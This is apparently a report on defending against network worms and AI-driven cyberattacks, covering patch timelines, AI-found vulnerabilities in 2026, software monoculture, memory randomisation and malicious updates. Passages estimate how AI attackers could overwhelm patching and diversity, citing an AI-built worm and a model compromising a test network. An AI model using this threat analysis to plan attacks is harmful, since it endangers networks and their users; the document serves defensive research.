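A patch removes a flaw, whereas a firewall only keeps attacks from reaching it. Every major network worm from Code Red to WannaCry exploited a flaw that the software's maker had already patched, so in principle patching could have stopped all of them. But by 2025 attackers were exploiting many flaws before a patch existed, and in 2026 AI models began to find flaws much faster than people could repair them.

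### From discovery to installation

When a friendly researcher finds a vulnerability, they report it privately to the software's maker, who writes and releases a patch. Owners of the affected machines then have to install it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder usually publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker finishes early.

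If an attacker finds the flaw first, the attack may come before anyone else knows there is something to fix. Even if someone else finds it first, releasing a patch reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. Owners then need to install the patch before attackers build an attack. The table shows how long owners had between the patch and the attack.

| Worm | Days from patch to worm |
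|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | no patch until the next morning |
| Code Red, 2001 | 23 |
| Slammer, 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster, 2003 | 26 |
| Witty, 2004 | 1 |
| Sasser, 2004 | 17 |
| Conficker, 2008 | 29 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 |

More time did not always help. Slammer's victims had had six months to install the patch. NotPetya exploited the same flaw as WannaCry 46 days later, after news outlets around the world had told people to patch it.

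Patching during an outbreak helps only if the worm spreads slowly or comes back. Slammer spread too fast for patching to help, but patches probably slowed Code Red's second outbreak.

### How fast people patch

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites use to encrypt connections. It let anyone read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords. The flaw and its patch became public on 7 April 2014, and attacks began within a day. Researchers who scanned the million most popular websites estimated that between 24% and 55% of those using encryption had been vulnerable at first. Two days after the announcement, 11% were still vulnerable, and almost two months later, 3% were.

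Between a fifth and almost half of the popular websites vulnerable to Heartbleed were still unpatched after two days, and 5–13% were still unpatched after two months. Patching is rarely faster, because Heartbleed was front-page news and popular websites have staff to maintain them.

Organisations often take weeks to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, catalogues these flaws, and the security firm Qualys tracks how quickly its customers fix them, counting each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases in 2025 were still open 28 days after CISA had listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no fix in prospect.

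The median fix took organisations nine days in both years, but the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

The figures in Verizon's annual study of data breaches look much worse. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures are probably worse because an organisation has fully fixed a flaw only when it has patched every affected machine. The count by machine is the better guide to how far a worm could spread. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so AI can't explain the decline.

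The true share of unpatched machines may be higher than 35%. Companies that pay a firm to look for vulnerabilities probably patch faster than those that don't, and CISA often lists a flaw some time after its patch comes out. In 2025, Qualys's customers had fixed only 12% of cases before the listing. The data doesn't include home computers.

### How soon the attacks come

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, calculates the average time from a patch to the first attack. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, it was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, meaning that the first attack came a day before the patch on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a figure of about −7 days for 2025.

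A few very early attacks can make the average negative, so this figure does not mean that attackers usually have a week's lead. If they exploit three flaws 90 days before the patch and seven others 30 days after it, the average is −6 days, even though owners had a month to fix seven of the ten. Zero-days do make up much of Mandiant's sample. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that they were 97 of the 138 flaws Mandiant analysed for 2023, when the average was still five days after the patch.

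The security firm VulnCheck covers more flaws, and its figures are less alarming. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities that the firm added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them on or before the day the flaws were published, down from 29% in 2025. But the median time from publication to listing also fell, from 120 days the year before to 80. A third of the flaws were in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress add-ons, so the sample is not typical of the flaws a worm would need.

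For about three-quarters of exploited flaws, the first known attack came after publication. Of the flaws first exploited after the patch in 2023, attackers exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to Mandiant figures reported by CPO Magazine.

AI may shorten these times. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Developers normally keep a flaw secret until they have a patch, but open-source projects work in public, where such clues are easy to find. If Madhavapeddy is right, secrecy protects users for less time and projects will have to release patches faster. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could already use published descriptions of flaws to exploit them.

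Attackers have also started using AI to find new flaws. Google has identified the first zero-day attack that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the flaw first.

So far, such attacks have not increased sharply. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These totals exclude any that went undetected, and they predate the strongest models of 2026. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in earlier years, even though the number of published flaws had risen 45% in six months.

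In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued patching rules with shorter deadlines for US federal agencies, partly because AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and an attack. The deadline is shortest when a machine is exposed to the Internet and attackers are already exploiting the flaw, can automate the attack, and gain a lot of control from it. CyberScoop reports that agencies then have three days to patch and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, since a patch does not remove an intruder.

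### The worms that never came

On 14 May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from somewhere else. It warned that a worm could exploit the flaw to spread as WannaCry had, and even issued patches for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. The Chinese security firm Antiy writes in *The Tag “Wormable” Should Not Be Totemized* that this was the first time Microsoft had officially called a flaw "wormable".

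SMBGhost, a flaw in Windows file sharing, followed in March 2020. News of it leaked two days before the patch, and security experts immediately called it wormable too. Antiy lists five flaws that have been called wormable since 2019, and none led to a worm on the scale of WannaCry.

Patching does not explain why BlueKeep produced no worm. Two weeks after the patch came out, Internet scans found nearly a million exposed machines without it. In early July, about 800,000 were still unpatched, more than twice as many as Code Red had infected.

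Unreliable attack code is a better explanation. Attackers first exploited BlueKeep on a noticeable scale in November 2019, almost six months after the patch, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont detected the attacks because decoy machines set up to catch them were crashing. If an attack works only one time in five, a worm using it spreads a fifth as fast as one whose attack always works, and each crash may alert the machine's owner.

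Newer versions of Windows were also harder to attack. BlueKeep did not affect Windows 8 or 10. It was a flaw in Remote Desktop, which is off by default and can be set to require a login before anyone can reach the vulnerable code. SMBGhost affected only two recent releases of Windows 10 and the matching server versions. By contrast, Blaster, Sasser, Conficker and WannaCry all attacked services that were on by default and required no login. To judge whether a flaw suits a worm, Antiy multiplies factors similar to those that limit what a single flaw can do, but it uses the share of machines that meet the attack's conditions instead of the share without the patch.

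Motive probably mattered as well. The criminals who did exploit BlueKeep used it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, which is most profitable when the owners don't notice.

For BlueKeep, the unreliable attacks and the lack of motive probably mattered more than patching. Patching may have helped more against SMBGhost, because Windows 10 installs updates automatically by default. Antiy says the public attack code for SMBGhost could only crash machines, but CISA warned in June 2020 that working code was available, so unreliable code can't be the whole explanation.

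AI is likely to weaken some of these protections more than others. A capable model might make unreliable attack code work nearly every time, and it would keep working on a worm even if there was no money in it. But it can't attack a service that is switched off or exploit a flaw that a machine doesn't have.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave the makers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with help from an earlier Claude model two versions before.

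Anthropic has also scanned open-source software, much of which depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which on 2 November stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
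| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious ones, or 14%, so the share had not improved in over five months. Some of the shortfall is because many of the reports are recent. Also, 3,225 reports went to maintainers without outside review, and some of those are surely wrong. But Anthropic said in May that a lack of capacity was part of the problem, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

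Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discovery of the flaws but found it odd that so few had patches, and criticized Anthropic for not releasing the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet judged the other nine.

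KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's numbers and found the criticism only partly justified. Outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without announcing who found them. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence about repairs to the commercial programs on most office computers, which may be going much better.

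Even a correct security report makes work for volunteer maintainers, who have to decide whether the flaw is real, how much it matters and whether the proposed fix breaks something else. Michał Górny, who maintains packages for Gentoo, a version of Linux, complains in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that "everyone and their chatbot became security researchers". Górny worries that overworked people may make software less secure by rushing to fix it.

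The official list of vulnerabilities is also under strain. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 2026, the US national database has promptly analysed only flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in critical or government software.

Attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that AI has found. Garrity counted 1,061 of these flaws and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped, but the count covers flaws that defenders found and reported, and an attacker who finds one with AI has no reason to report it. In VulnCheck's own data, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. If many of those are flaws that somebody else had also discovered,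 an unpatched flaw is unlikely to stay secret for long.

AI already helps repair code when the code's owner is also the one fixing it. In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. TNW (2026) reports that for open-source software, a person still has to approve each patch that Anthropic's scans propose. Human review is slow, but a bad patch in a popular program could break millions of machines. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to fund repairs and ways to automate them.

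### What automatic updates can and can't do

Automatic updates shorten the last step, from patch to installation. A simple model based on Abbasi's figures shows how much this could help. Suppose that 9% of machines never get a patch and that the others install it at a steady rate. The share still unpatched after *t* days is then

u = 0.09 + 0.91 e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average delay, in days, among the machines that do get it. For 35% to remain after 28 days, τ must be about 22. The table compares that with automatic updates that take one day on average.

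| When the attack comes | Unpatched, average delay 22 days | Unpatched, average delay 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 100% | 100% |
| 6 hours after | 99% | 80% |
| 1 day after | 96% | 42% |
| 1 week after | 76% | 9% |
| 4 weeks after | 35% | 9% |

The model is rough, partly because Qualys starts counting when CISA lists a flaw rather than when the patch comes out. Still, it shows that automatic updates make the biggest difference against attacks that come between a day and a few weeks after the patch, as most of the worms of the 2000s did. They help only a little against an attack that comes within hours of the patch, and they don't help against a zero-day until the maker has written a patch.

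Automatic updates also don't reach the last 9%. Many cheap devices have no working update system, and makers stop supporting old products while people still use them. Companies often delay updates to test them first, since a faulty one can stop a whole business. An attacker who takes over an automatic update system can also reach every machine that accepts updates from it.

Fast patching would greatly weaken the tested attacker when it runs on an open-weight model, because known flaws are one of its main ways in. Patches don't fix weak passwords or bad settings, but they would slow the attacker as well as reduce its targets. If patches had removed 65% of the possible victims of a household worm that doubles every three days, owners would have about twelve days to clean the average infected device, instead of about four. But household devices are among the least likely to get patches. When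 one of the best closed models directs the attack, patching does not protect against the zero-days it finds.

Patching would not stop the stronger attacker's first wave, which could rely on zero-days. The software's maker would have to notice the attack, understand the flaw and ship a fix during the outbreak, and the attacker could then switch to another flaw. Defenders' best chance would be to find and fix those flaws beforehand, using models as good as the attacker's. The rising number of duplicate reports suggests that different searchers find many of the same flaws, which helps whoever acts first. But a patch protects a machine only once it is installed, and most of the flaws reported in open-source software by November 2026 had no patch.

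## Software monoculture and diversity

An attacker can use a flaw only against machines that run the flawed software, so an attack on a Windows flaw does not affect a Mac. The share of machines running that software is the remaining factor in the upper bound on how many unpatched, reachable machines an attacker can infect through a single flaw. In 2003, a group of security experts warned that this share was close to 100% for Windows.

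### The case against Windows

A *monoculture* is a population of machines that run the same software and so have the same flaws. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin the whole harvest if everyone plants the same variety. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the term to Microsoft. They cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002, and another that its market share was above 97%.

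Geer and colleagues based their argument on the difference between random failures and spreading ones. Spare machines protect against random failures. If two servers each fail one day in a hundred, independently, both are down only one day in 10,000. But a worm that infects the first server will infect the spare through the same flaw. They called this "cascade failure" and thought the only protection was to use different kinds of machine.

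They also expected Windows to have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its rivals. They estimated that its code was four to six times as large and assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Most of the predicted difference comes from the squaring, which is only a rule of thumb.

The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" argued that users couldn't easily leave Windows because their documents and colleagues depended on Microsoft Office. It called for Microsoft to publish the specifications that rivals needed and to offer its programs on other operating systems. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

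The paper's publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case, although the researchers said their conclusions were their own. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security consultancy @Stake after the paper came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The paper's claim that the 50% limit would remove the risk of monoculture is too strong. Cutting a system's share from 94% to 50% lowers the maximum share of machines that malware for that system could infect by a little less than half. A worm that tries random addresses would also spread about half as fast. If half of Slammer's victims had run other software, its infections would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of the published 8.5. The main benefit of the limit is that half the machines would still be working after an attack.

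Windows' market share also overstated how many computers a single flaw could expose. Geer and colleagues cited Slammer as a worm that attacked millions of Windows computers, but it infected only about 75,000, because the flaw was in database software that few Windows computers ran. Blaster attacked a part of Windows that was on by default, but its 8 million infections were still less than 5% of the computers then online.

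### The replies

Some critics thought that if users switched systems, attackers would simply follow them. *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes Michael Gartenberg, a technology analyst, who said that any popular system attracts attackers and that Mac users often had viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was above 10%. This is good evidence against the idea that Macs are inherently safe, but it doesn't address Geer and colleagues' point that one attack would not hit Macs and Windows computers together.

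A workshop for the US Air Force in October 2007 produced a better reply. The Air Force was about to require almost identical software on all its new desktop computers, and wanted to know whether this was dangerous. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, gives the conclusions that he and Ken Birman, both computer scientists at Cornell University, drew from the discussion. They separated three kinds of attack:

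| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical machines | Effect of varied machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | mistakes in how people set machines up | safer, because experts can perfect one setup | riskier, because somebody will get one wrong |
| Technology | flaws in the software itself | riskier, because one flaw opens them all | safer |
| Trust | machines that accept requests from their neighbours | fewer ways to capture the first machine | more ways to capture the first machine |

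In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops and to rely on automatic methods that make each copy of a program slightly different. They called that combination "a very sensible defense".

The advice depends on configuration mistakes being the most common way into a system. The participants believed this but had no data on it. They also set aside the question of cost, which Bruce Schneier (not Fred Schneider of Cornell) took up in *Software Monoculture* in December 2010. Schneier had been one of Geer's co-authors but now had second thoughts.

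Schneier wrote that running two systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and that one system locked down by experts is safer than two looked after by less skilled people. He had also come to think that computers differ more than the potatoes in a monoculture do. Two machines with the same operating system may have different firewalls, settings, patches and antivirus programs. By his figures, the Storm botnet had infected 1 to 10 million of more than a billion vulnerable machines. Even the highest serious guess at Storm's size, 15 million PCs over nine months, would be at most 1.5% of those machines.

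Schneier's last objection was that two systems are "little better than one", in contrast to the hundreds of varieties of potato that South American farmers grow. He is right if the aim is to make a large outbreak impossible. Keeping any one flaw from affecting more than 5% of machines would require at least 20 equally popular systems, and the market for personal computers has never supported more than about three. But a second system helps greatly if the aim is to keep some machines running, and it works best when the two share little code. Among 11 operating systems compared using 18 years of entries in the US national vulnerability database, several combinations had few flaws in common.

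Running the same software on many machines can also help defenders. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that copies of the same program watch for attacks together, so that the first to detect one could warn the rest. A single patch also protects every copy, while a world with 20 operating systems would need 20 teams to write patches.

### One network or the whole world

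Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in scale, since Birman and Schneider wrote about a single organisation's network and Geer and colleagues wrote about a whole society.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one operating system. A company that runs one system has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it splits its machines evenly between two systems, the attacker has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of getting into at least one and a 0.1² = 1% chance of getting into both. When the machines trust one another, an attacker who gets into either half can soon reach the other, so the risk of losing everything nearly doubles to 19%. When the halves are well separated, the risk falls to 1%.

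Suppose that two unconnected companies each run a single system, and the two systems are different. Each company has a 10% chance of disaster, but the chance that both have one is only 1%, and neither has to pay for a second set of experts. Variety between organisations therefore achieves most of what Geer and colleagues wanted, at much lower cost than variety within each one. It is also the kind of variety that matters for a simultaneous global compromise.

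### Market shares now

No government imposed the 50% limit, but the spread of phones had a similar effect. The table gives rounded figures from commonly cited industry counts for 2025.

| Market | Rough share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems on desktops and laptops | Windows 70% | web traffic |
| Operating systems on phones | Android 70%, Apple's iOS just under 30% | web traffic |
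| Web browsers | browsers built on Google's Chromium code, over 75% | web traffic |
| Rented computing in the cloud | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | spending |

No operating system reached half of web traffic when computers and phones were counted together. Many offices still run almost only Windows, so the greater variety of systems has protected the world as a whole more than it has protected a typical company.

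None of these shares can be used directly in the upper bound as a share of machines. Web traffic leaves out servers, routers and cameras, which hardly anyone browses from, and spending on cloud services is a poor measure of how many machines share a flaw. The figures also don't account for code that different products share. Android, most servers and many household devices use the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel could in principle affect billions of devices, but they run so many different versions that one attack would be unlikely to work on all of them.

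Cloud computing creates another kind of sameness. Customers who share a physical server may run quite different systems, but they all depend on the software that divides the server among them. As Schneider pointed out, an attacker who takes over that software controls every customer's system on the server.

### Log4j

In December 2021 a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record what they do. Apple, Amazon, Cisco and many other companies had Log4j in their products or services. A business could have bought software from ten suppliers, run it on both Windows and Linux, and still had the same flaw in all of it.

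An official at CISA estimated that the Log4j vulnerability affected hundreds of millions of devices. Google found that about 17,000 packages in the main public collection of Java code, 4% of the total, depended on the vulnerable part of Log4j. Most depended on it indirectly, through another package or a chain of several, so many owners didn't know they were running it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

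Attackers began exploiting Log4j immediately, but no large worm followed. The variety of products that used Log4j probably helped, because each passed information to it in its own way, and an attack on one often had to be changed to work on another. This hinders a worm with a fixed attack, but adapting a known attack to an unfamiliar program is the kind of task AI systems have become good at.

### A small population

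After Slammer, Moore and colleagues calculated that a fast worm could infect even a small population of vulnerable machines within an hour. The Witty worm did this in March 2004, attacking firewall and monitoring products from a single company, Internet Security Systems. Shannon and Moore estimated in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that it infected at most 12,000 machines, nearly all of the vulnerable ones, in about 45 minutes.

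Only about one in 360,000 addresses belonged to a vulnerable machine. But at Witty's peak, each infected machine sent an average of 970 random probes a second, enough to find a target in about six minutes. The worm then damaged the machines by overwriting random parts of their hard disks. Within 12 hours, half of them had stopped sending probes, largely because the worm had crashed them.

The victims had all installed security software, so they had done more than most people to protect themselves. The worm arrived only a day after the flaw and its patch became public. Shannon and Moore concluded that a worm could exploit any "minimally deployed" program with a suitable flaw in the same way.

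The Witty worm reached less than 0.01% of the more than 160 million machines online, because the rest didn't run the software it attacked. The software's rarity didn't protect the machines that did run it. Rarity had helped their users mainly because attackers took little interest in the software, and they can rely on that less as AI makes it easier to look for flaws in obscure programs.

### The same passwords everywhere

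The Mirai botnet of 2016 infected cameras, video recorders and routers from dozens of manufacturers. Many manufacturers shipped their products with a standard user name and password, which buyers seldom changed. Mirai logged in using a list of 62 such pairs, so it did not need a flaw common to the devices' software.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracks the botnet from August 2016 to February 2017. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then stayed at 200,000 to 300,000. The well-known figure of 600,000 was a brief peak at the end of November, after someone added an attack on a flaw in certain routers. Guessing passwords therefore accounts for only about half of the peak. By the end of February, the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices.

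Many of the Mirai-infected devices that researchers could identify came from a few large makers, including Dahua, Huawei and ZTE. This was less of a monoculture than Windows, but a few companies' careless decisions still did much to determine how far Mirai spread. The devices also had several types of processor, but this hardly hindered Mirai's creators, who could prepare a version of the malware for each.

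Britain has banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024. But old devices stay in use for years, and Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes exposed default passwords as a continuing problem. Newer botnets cover at least as wide a range of hardware. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reports that an attack by Aisuru in October 2025 came from devices including Linksys and Totolink routers, cameras, video recorders and Zyxel firewalls.

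Counting brands or operating systems would not have revealed the weakness that Mirai exploited. In Birman and Schneider's table, it would fall under configuration, where variety offers no protection. One careful, well-tested setup would have helped a great deal.

### Routers that fail together

Some monocultures are local. An Internet provider often supplies the same few router models to all its customers, so a problem with one model can take a large part of a region offline.

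On 27 November 2016, about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost some or all of their service. Krebs on Security (2016) reported that the new version of Mirai, with the added router attack, had infected their routers. Deutsche Telekom said that the attempts to infect the routers had failed but had overloaded them until they crashed. An outside test supports this explanation, which the company had an obvious reason to prefer. ESMT's *Mirai goes Deutsche Telekom* reports that Comsecuris, a security firm, found that the routers didn't have the flaw and had crashed under the attack traffic.

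A count of infections would leave out those 900,000 routers, because their software was different enough to keep the malware out. But they shared another weakness that made them crash when the malware contacted them. About 96% of the company's customers had no trouble. At least eight of its router models were unaffected, so variety among the models probably kept the outage from being much larger. The company fixed the affected routers by blocking outside access to their maintenance connection and sending out new software.

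The American case was worse because the damage was permanent. Between 25 and 27 October 2023, an attacker used malware called Chalubo to get into the routers of a single US provider and then destroyed their built-in software, so customers had to replace the hardware. The Hacker News (2024) reported that more than 600,000 routers of three models were affected, which is still the best-known figure.

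Lumen (2024), the network company that investigated the attack, has since revised its account. It now puts the number of ruined routers at "hundreds of thousands", and thinks that the attack mainly affected those made by ActionTec. About 49% of the provider's modems vanished from Internet scans, but these included other makes, which the provider may have taken offline to limit the damage. The number of addresses showing an ActionTec device fell by about 179,000 between one day's scan and the next, so the number of ruined routers may have been well below 600,000.

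Much of the provider's territory was rural, and Lumen worried that people there had lost access to emergency services. The 600,000 routers were only about 0.01% of 5 billion devices worldwide.

The attacker seems to have chosen to limit the destruction to that small share, so it would be wrong to credit diversity. Chalubo was active on many other networks, and in one 30-day period more than 330,000 IP addresses were in contact with its control servers for at least two days. Yet the attacker destroyed routers at only one provider, using one of about 45 control panels that Lumen found. Nobody has publicly established how the malware got in, so it is unclear how many other routers had the same weakness.

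### Making identical programs differ

*Artificial diversity* makes each copy of a program different in ways its users don't notice, so they keep the convenience of a monoculture. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, took the idea from biology. They noted that people had recognized that diversity limits an infection's spread as early as 1989, after the Morris worm infected only a few types of machine.

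A programming language leaves many details open, such as where in memory a program keeps each piece of data. Every copy of a program handled these details the same way, so an attack that worked on one copy would work on thousands. Forrest and colleagues proposed randomizing them in each copy.

They tested this on a *buffer overflow*, an attack that sends a program more data than it has made room for, so that the excess overwrites the memory next to it. The attacker has to know what is stored where. The researchers changed a *compiler*, the tool that turns a programmer's code into a runnable program, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to the larger blocks of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program. Two other programs ran at practically the same speed as before.

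The test covered a single attack, and the padding had only eight possible sizes, so an attacker who guessed the size for one block would be right one time in eight. Forrest and colleagues also pointed out that their change disrupted only one step of the attack.

The modern version is *address space layout randomisation*, which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would build this into Windows Vista, and CIO Insight reported that Geer felt "total vindication". He was only partly vindicated, because Microsoft had accepted that a monoculture was dangerous but kept it and made the copies differ, which is closer to what Birman and Schneider later recommended. All the main operating systems now do something similar.

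The protection depends on how many layouts are possible and on what happens after a wrong guess, which usually crashes the program. If *n* layouts are equally likely, a guess is right with probability 1/*n*. The table applies this to a worm that otherwise behaves like Slammer.

| Possible layouts | Published doubling time, if the program restarts with a new layout | Machines infected, if it stays down |
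|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 seconds | 75,000 |
| 256 | 36 minutes | about 290 |
| 65,536 | 6.4 days | about 1 |

Windows Vista loaded each program at one of 256 randomly chosen positions, and current 64-bit systems use far more. With 256 layouts and automatic restarts, Slammer would have spread about as fast as Code Red. It would still have infected every vulnerable machine eventually, but people would have had hours to respond. Without restarts, it would have infected only a few hundred machines and crashed the other 75,000 or so. The Air Force workshop considered this a serious drawback, because randomisation turns a break-in into an outage, and a military network can't tolerate either.

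The benefit is hard to measure in real outbreaks. Vista had fewer infections than Windows XP, but it also introduced several other protections. Differences in memory layout were probably one reason attacks exploiting the BlueKeep vulnerability kept crashing their targets in 2019.

Randomisation works only while the layout stays secret. Some flaws, such as Heartbleed, let an attacker read a program's memory, which can reveal the layout. Researchers have defeated several randomisation schemes over a network. Randomisation also doesn't protect against default passwords, bad settings or a program that is designed to follow instructions and receives a harmful one, as happened with Log4j.

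### An attacker that adapts

A fixed attack takes almost the same work to create whether it hits a thousand machines or a billion. Software diversity forces the attacker to repeat that work for each different kind of target. This was a strong defence when each new attack took a skilled person days or weeks, but AI systems can do more and more of the work themselves. The worm that Guan and colleagues built took control of 70% of an undefended network that mixed versions of Linux and Windows.

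AI can already attack networks cheaply enough to weaken the protection that software diversity provides. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 and 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardened test network. If a million company networks differed so much that each required the same amount of new work, attacking them all would cost $168 million and take 15.4 million hours, or about 64 days with 10,000 copies of the model working at once. That is still far slower than Slammer, which infected more than 90% of its vulnerable population in under ten minutes.

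The main benefit diversity still provides is those two months, which give defenders time to notice the attack, warn one another and cut off the attacker's computing power. An attacker could move faster than estimated, because real networks resemble one another and it could reuse much of what it learned. But the estimate could also be too short, since AISI's network had no active defenders and the model did not have to find its own way in.

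Software diversity helps slow the tested attacker when it runs on an open-weight model, because that version already fails often and each unfamiliar system gives it another chance to fail. Diversity slows the attack less when one of the best closed models directs it, and both versions can easily exploit a default password. Companies can get more protection from diversity by keeping a list of the components in their software, so that they can quickly find where they use the next vulnerable component like Log4j. Separate logins for each kind of system would stop a break-in on one from leading straight to the others.

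Having three or four popular systems instead of one would hardly delay the stronger attacker, which can find zero-days in most widely used software. It could look for a second flaw that reveals a program's memory layout, so randomisation would add some work and cause an occasional crash. Rare and old systems would probably stay uninfected longest, but only because the attacker had not yet targeted them, and Witty's victims show that rarity gives little protection once an attacker does.

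Diversity would still make it harder to bring everything down at once. When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows machines in July 2024, Macs and Linux servers kept working. An organisation can keep its backups and emergency communications on different software from its everyday computers, with different passwords and no permanent connection between them. Even a very capable attacker would then have to compromise both sets of systems before the organisation lost the means to recover.

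## Attacks through trusted software updates

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by sending its customers a faulty update. No malware was involved, and the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The outage is still the best measurement of how far and how fast something harmful can spread through a software update, which, unlike a worm, doesn't have to get past firewalls and patches.

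### Why updates get through

A self-updating program periodically contacts its maker's server and installs any newer version it finds. Firewalls and home routers allow these outgoing connections, and malware sent this way doesn't need a flaw in the machine, because the updater installs whatever the maker sends. The maker usually offers the same file to all its customers at once, so an attacker has to break into only one company to put malware into that file.

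The upper bound on what one flaw can do doesn't apply to malicious updates, but the time a bad version stays available does limit its reach. If each machine checked for updates once a day at a random time, a version available for 78 minutes would reach 5.4% of the machines (78 of the day's 1,440 minutes). If they checked every hour, it would reach every machine that was switched on.

A few companies could reach a large share of the world through software updates. Windows runs on about 1.4 billion machines by Microsoft's count, and Apple and Google each count more than two billion devices. No attacker is known to have taken over the main update system of any of the three. The known attacks went through smaller companies and volunteer projects.

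### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for intruders, mostly on the computers of large organisations. It works deep inside Windows, so a fault in Falcon can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC the company released a data file to help Falcon recognise attacks, and Falcon crashed when it read the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27. Many affected computers crashed every time they started and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

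Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, which it said was less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is 0.17% of the world's devices, assuming there are 5 billion. On average, the update crashed about 109,000 machines a minute, more than Slammer infected in its whole outbreak. Even so, it would take almost 300 such updates at the same time to disable half of the world's devices.

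The update could reach only CrowdStrike customers' Windows machines that were online during the 78 minutes. It was the middle of the night in America, so many office computers there were probably off.

### Four attacks through trusted software

Attackers have reached millions of machines through updates, but often used very few of them.

| Attack | Who received the infected software | How many the attackers went on to use or damage | Time until somebody found it |
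|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | 2.27 million computers | 40 | 4 weeks |
| NotPetya, 2017 | users of a program on about 1 million computers | no reliable count, but tens of thousands at least | 10 weeks after the first infected update |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | up to 18,000 organisations | about 100 companies and 9 US agencies | almost 9 months |
| XZ, 2024 | users of test versions of Linux | none known | 5 weeks |

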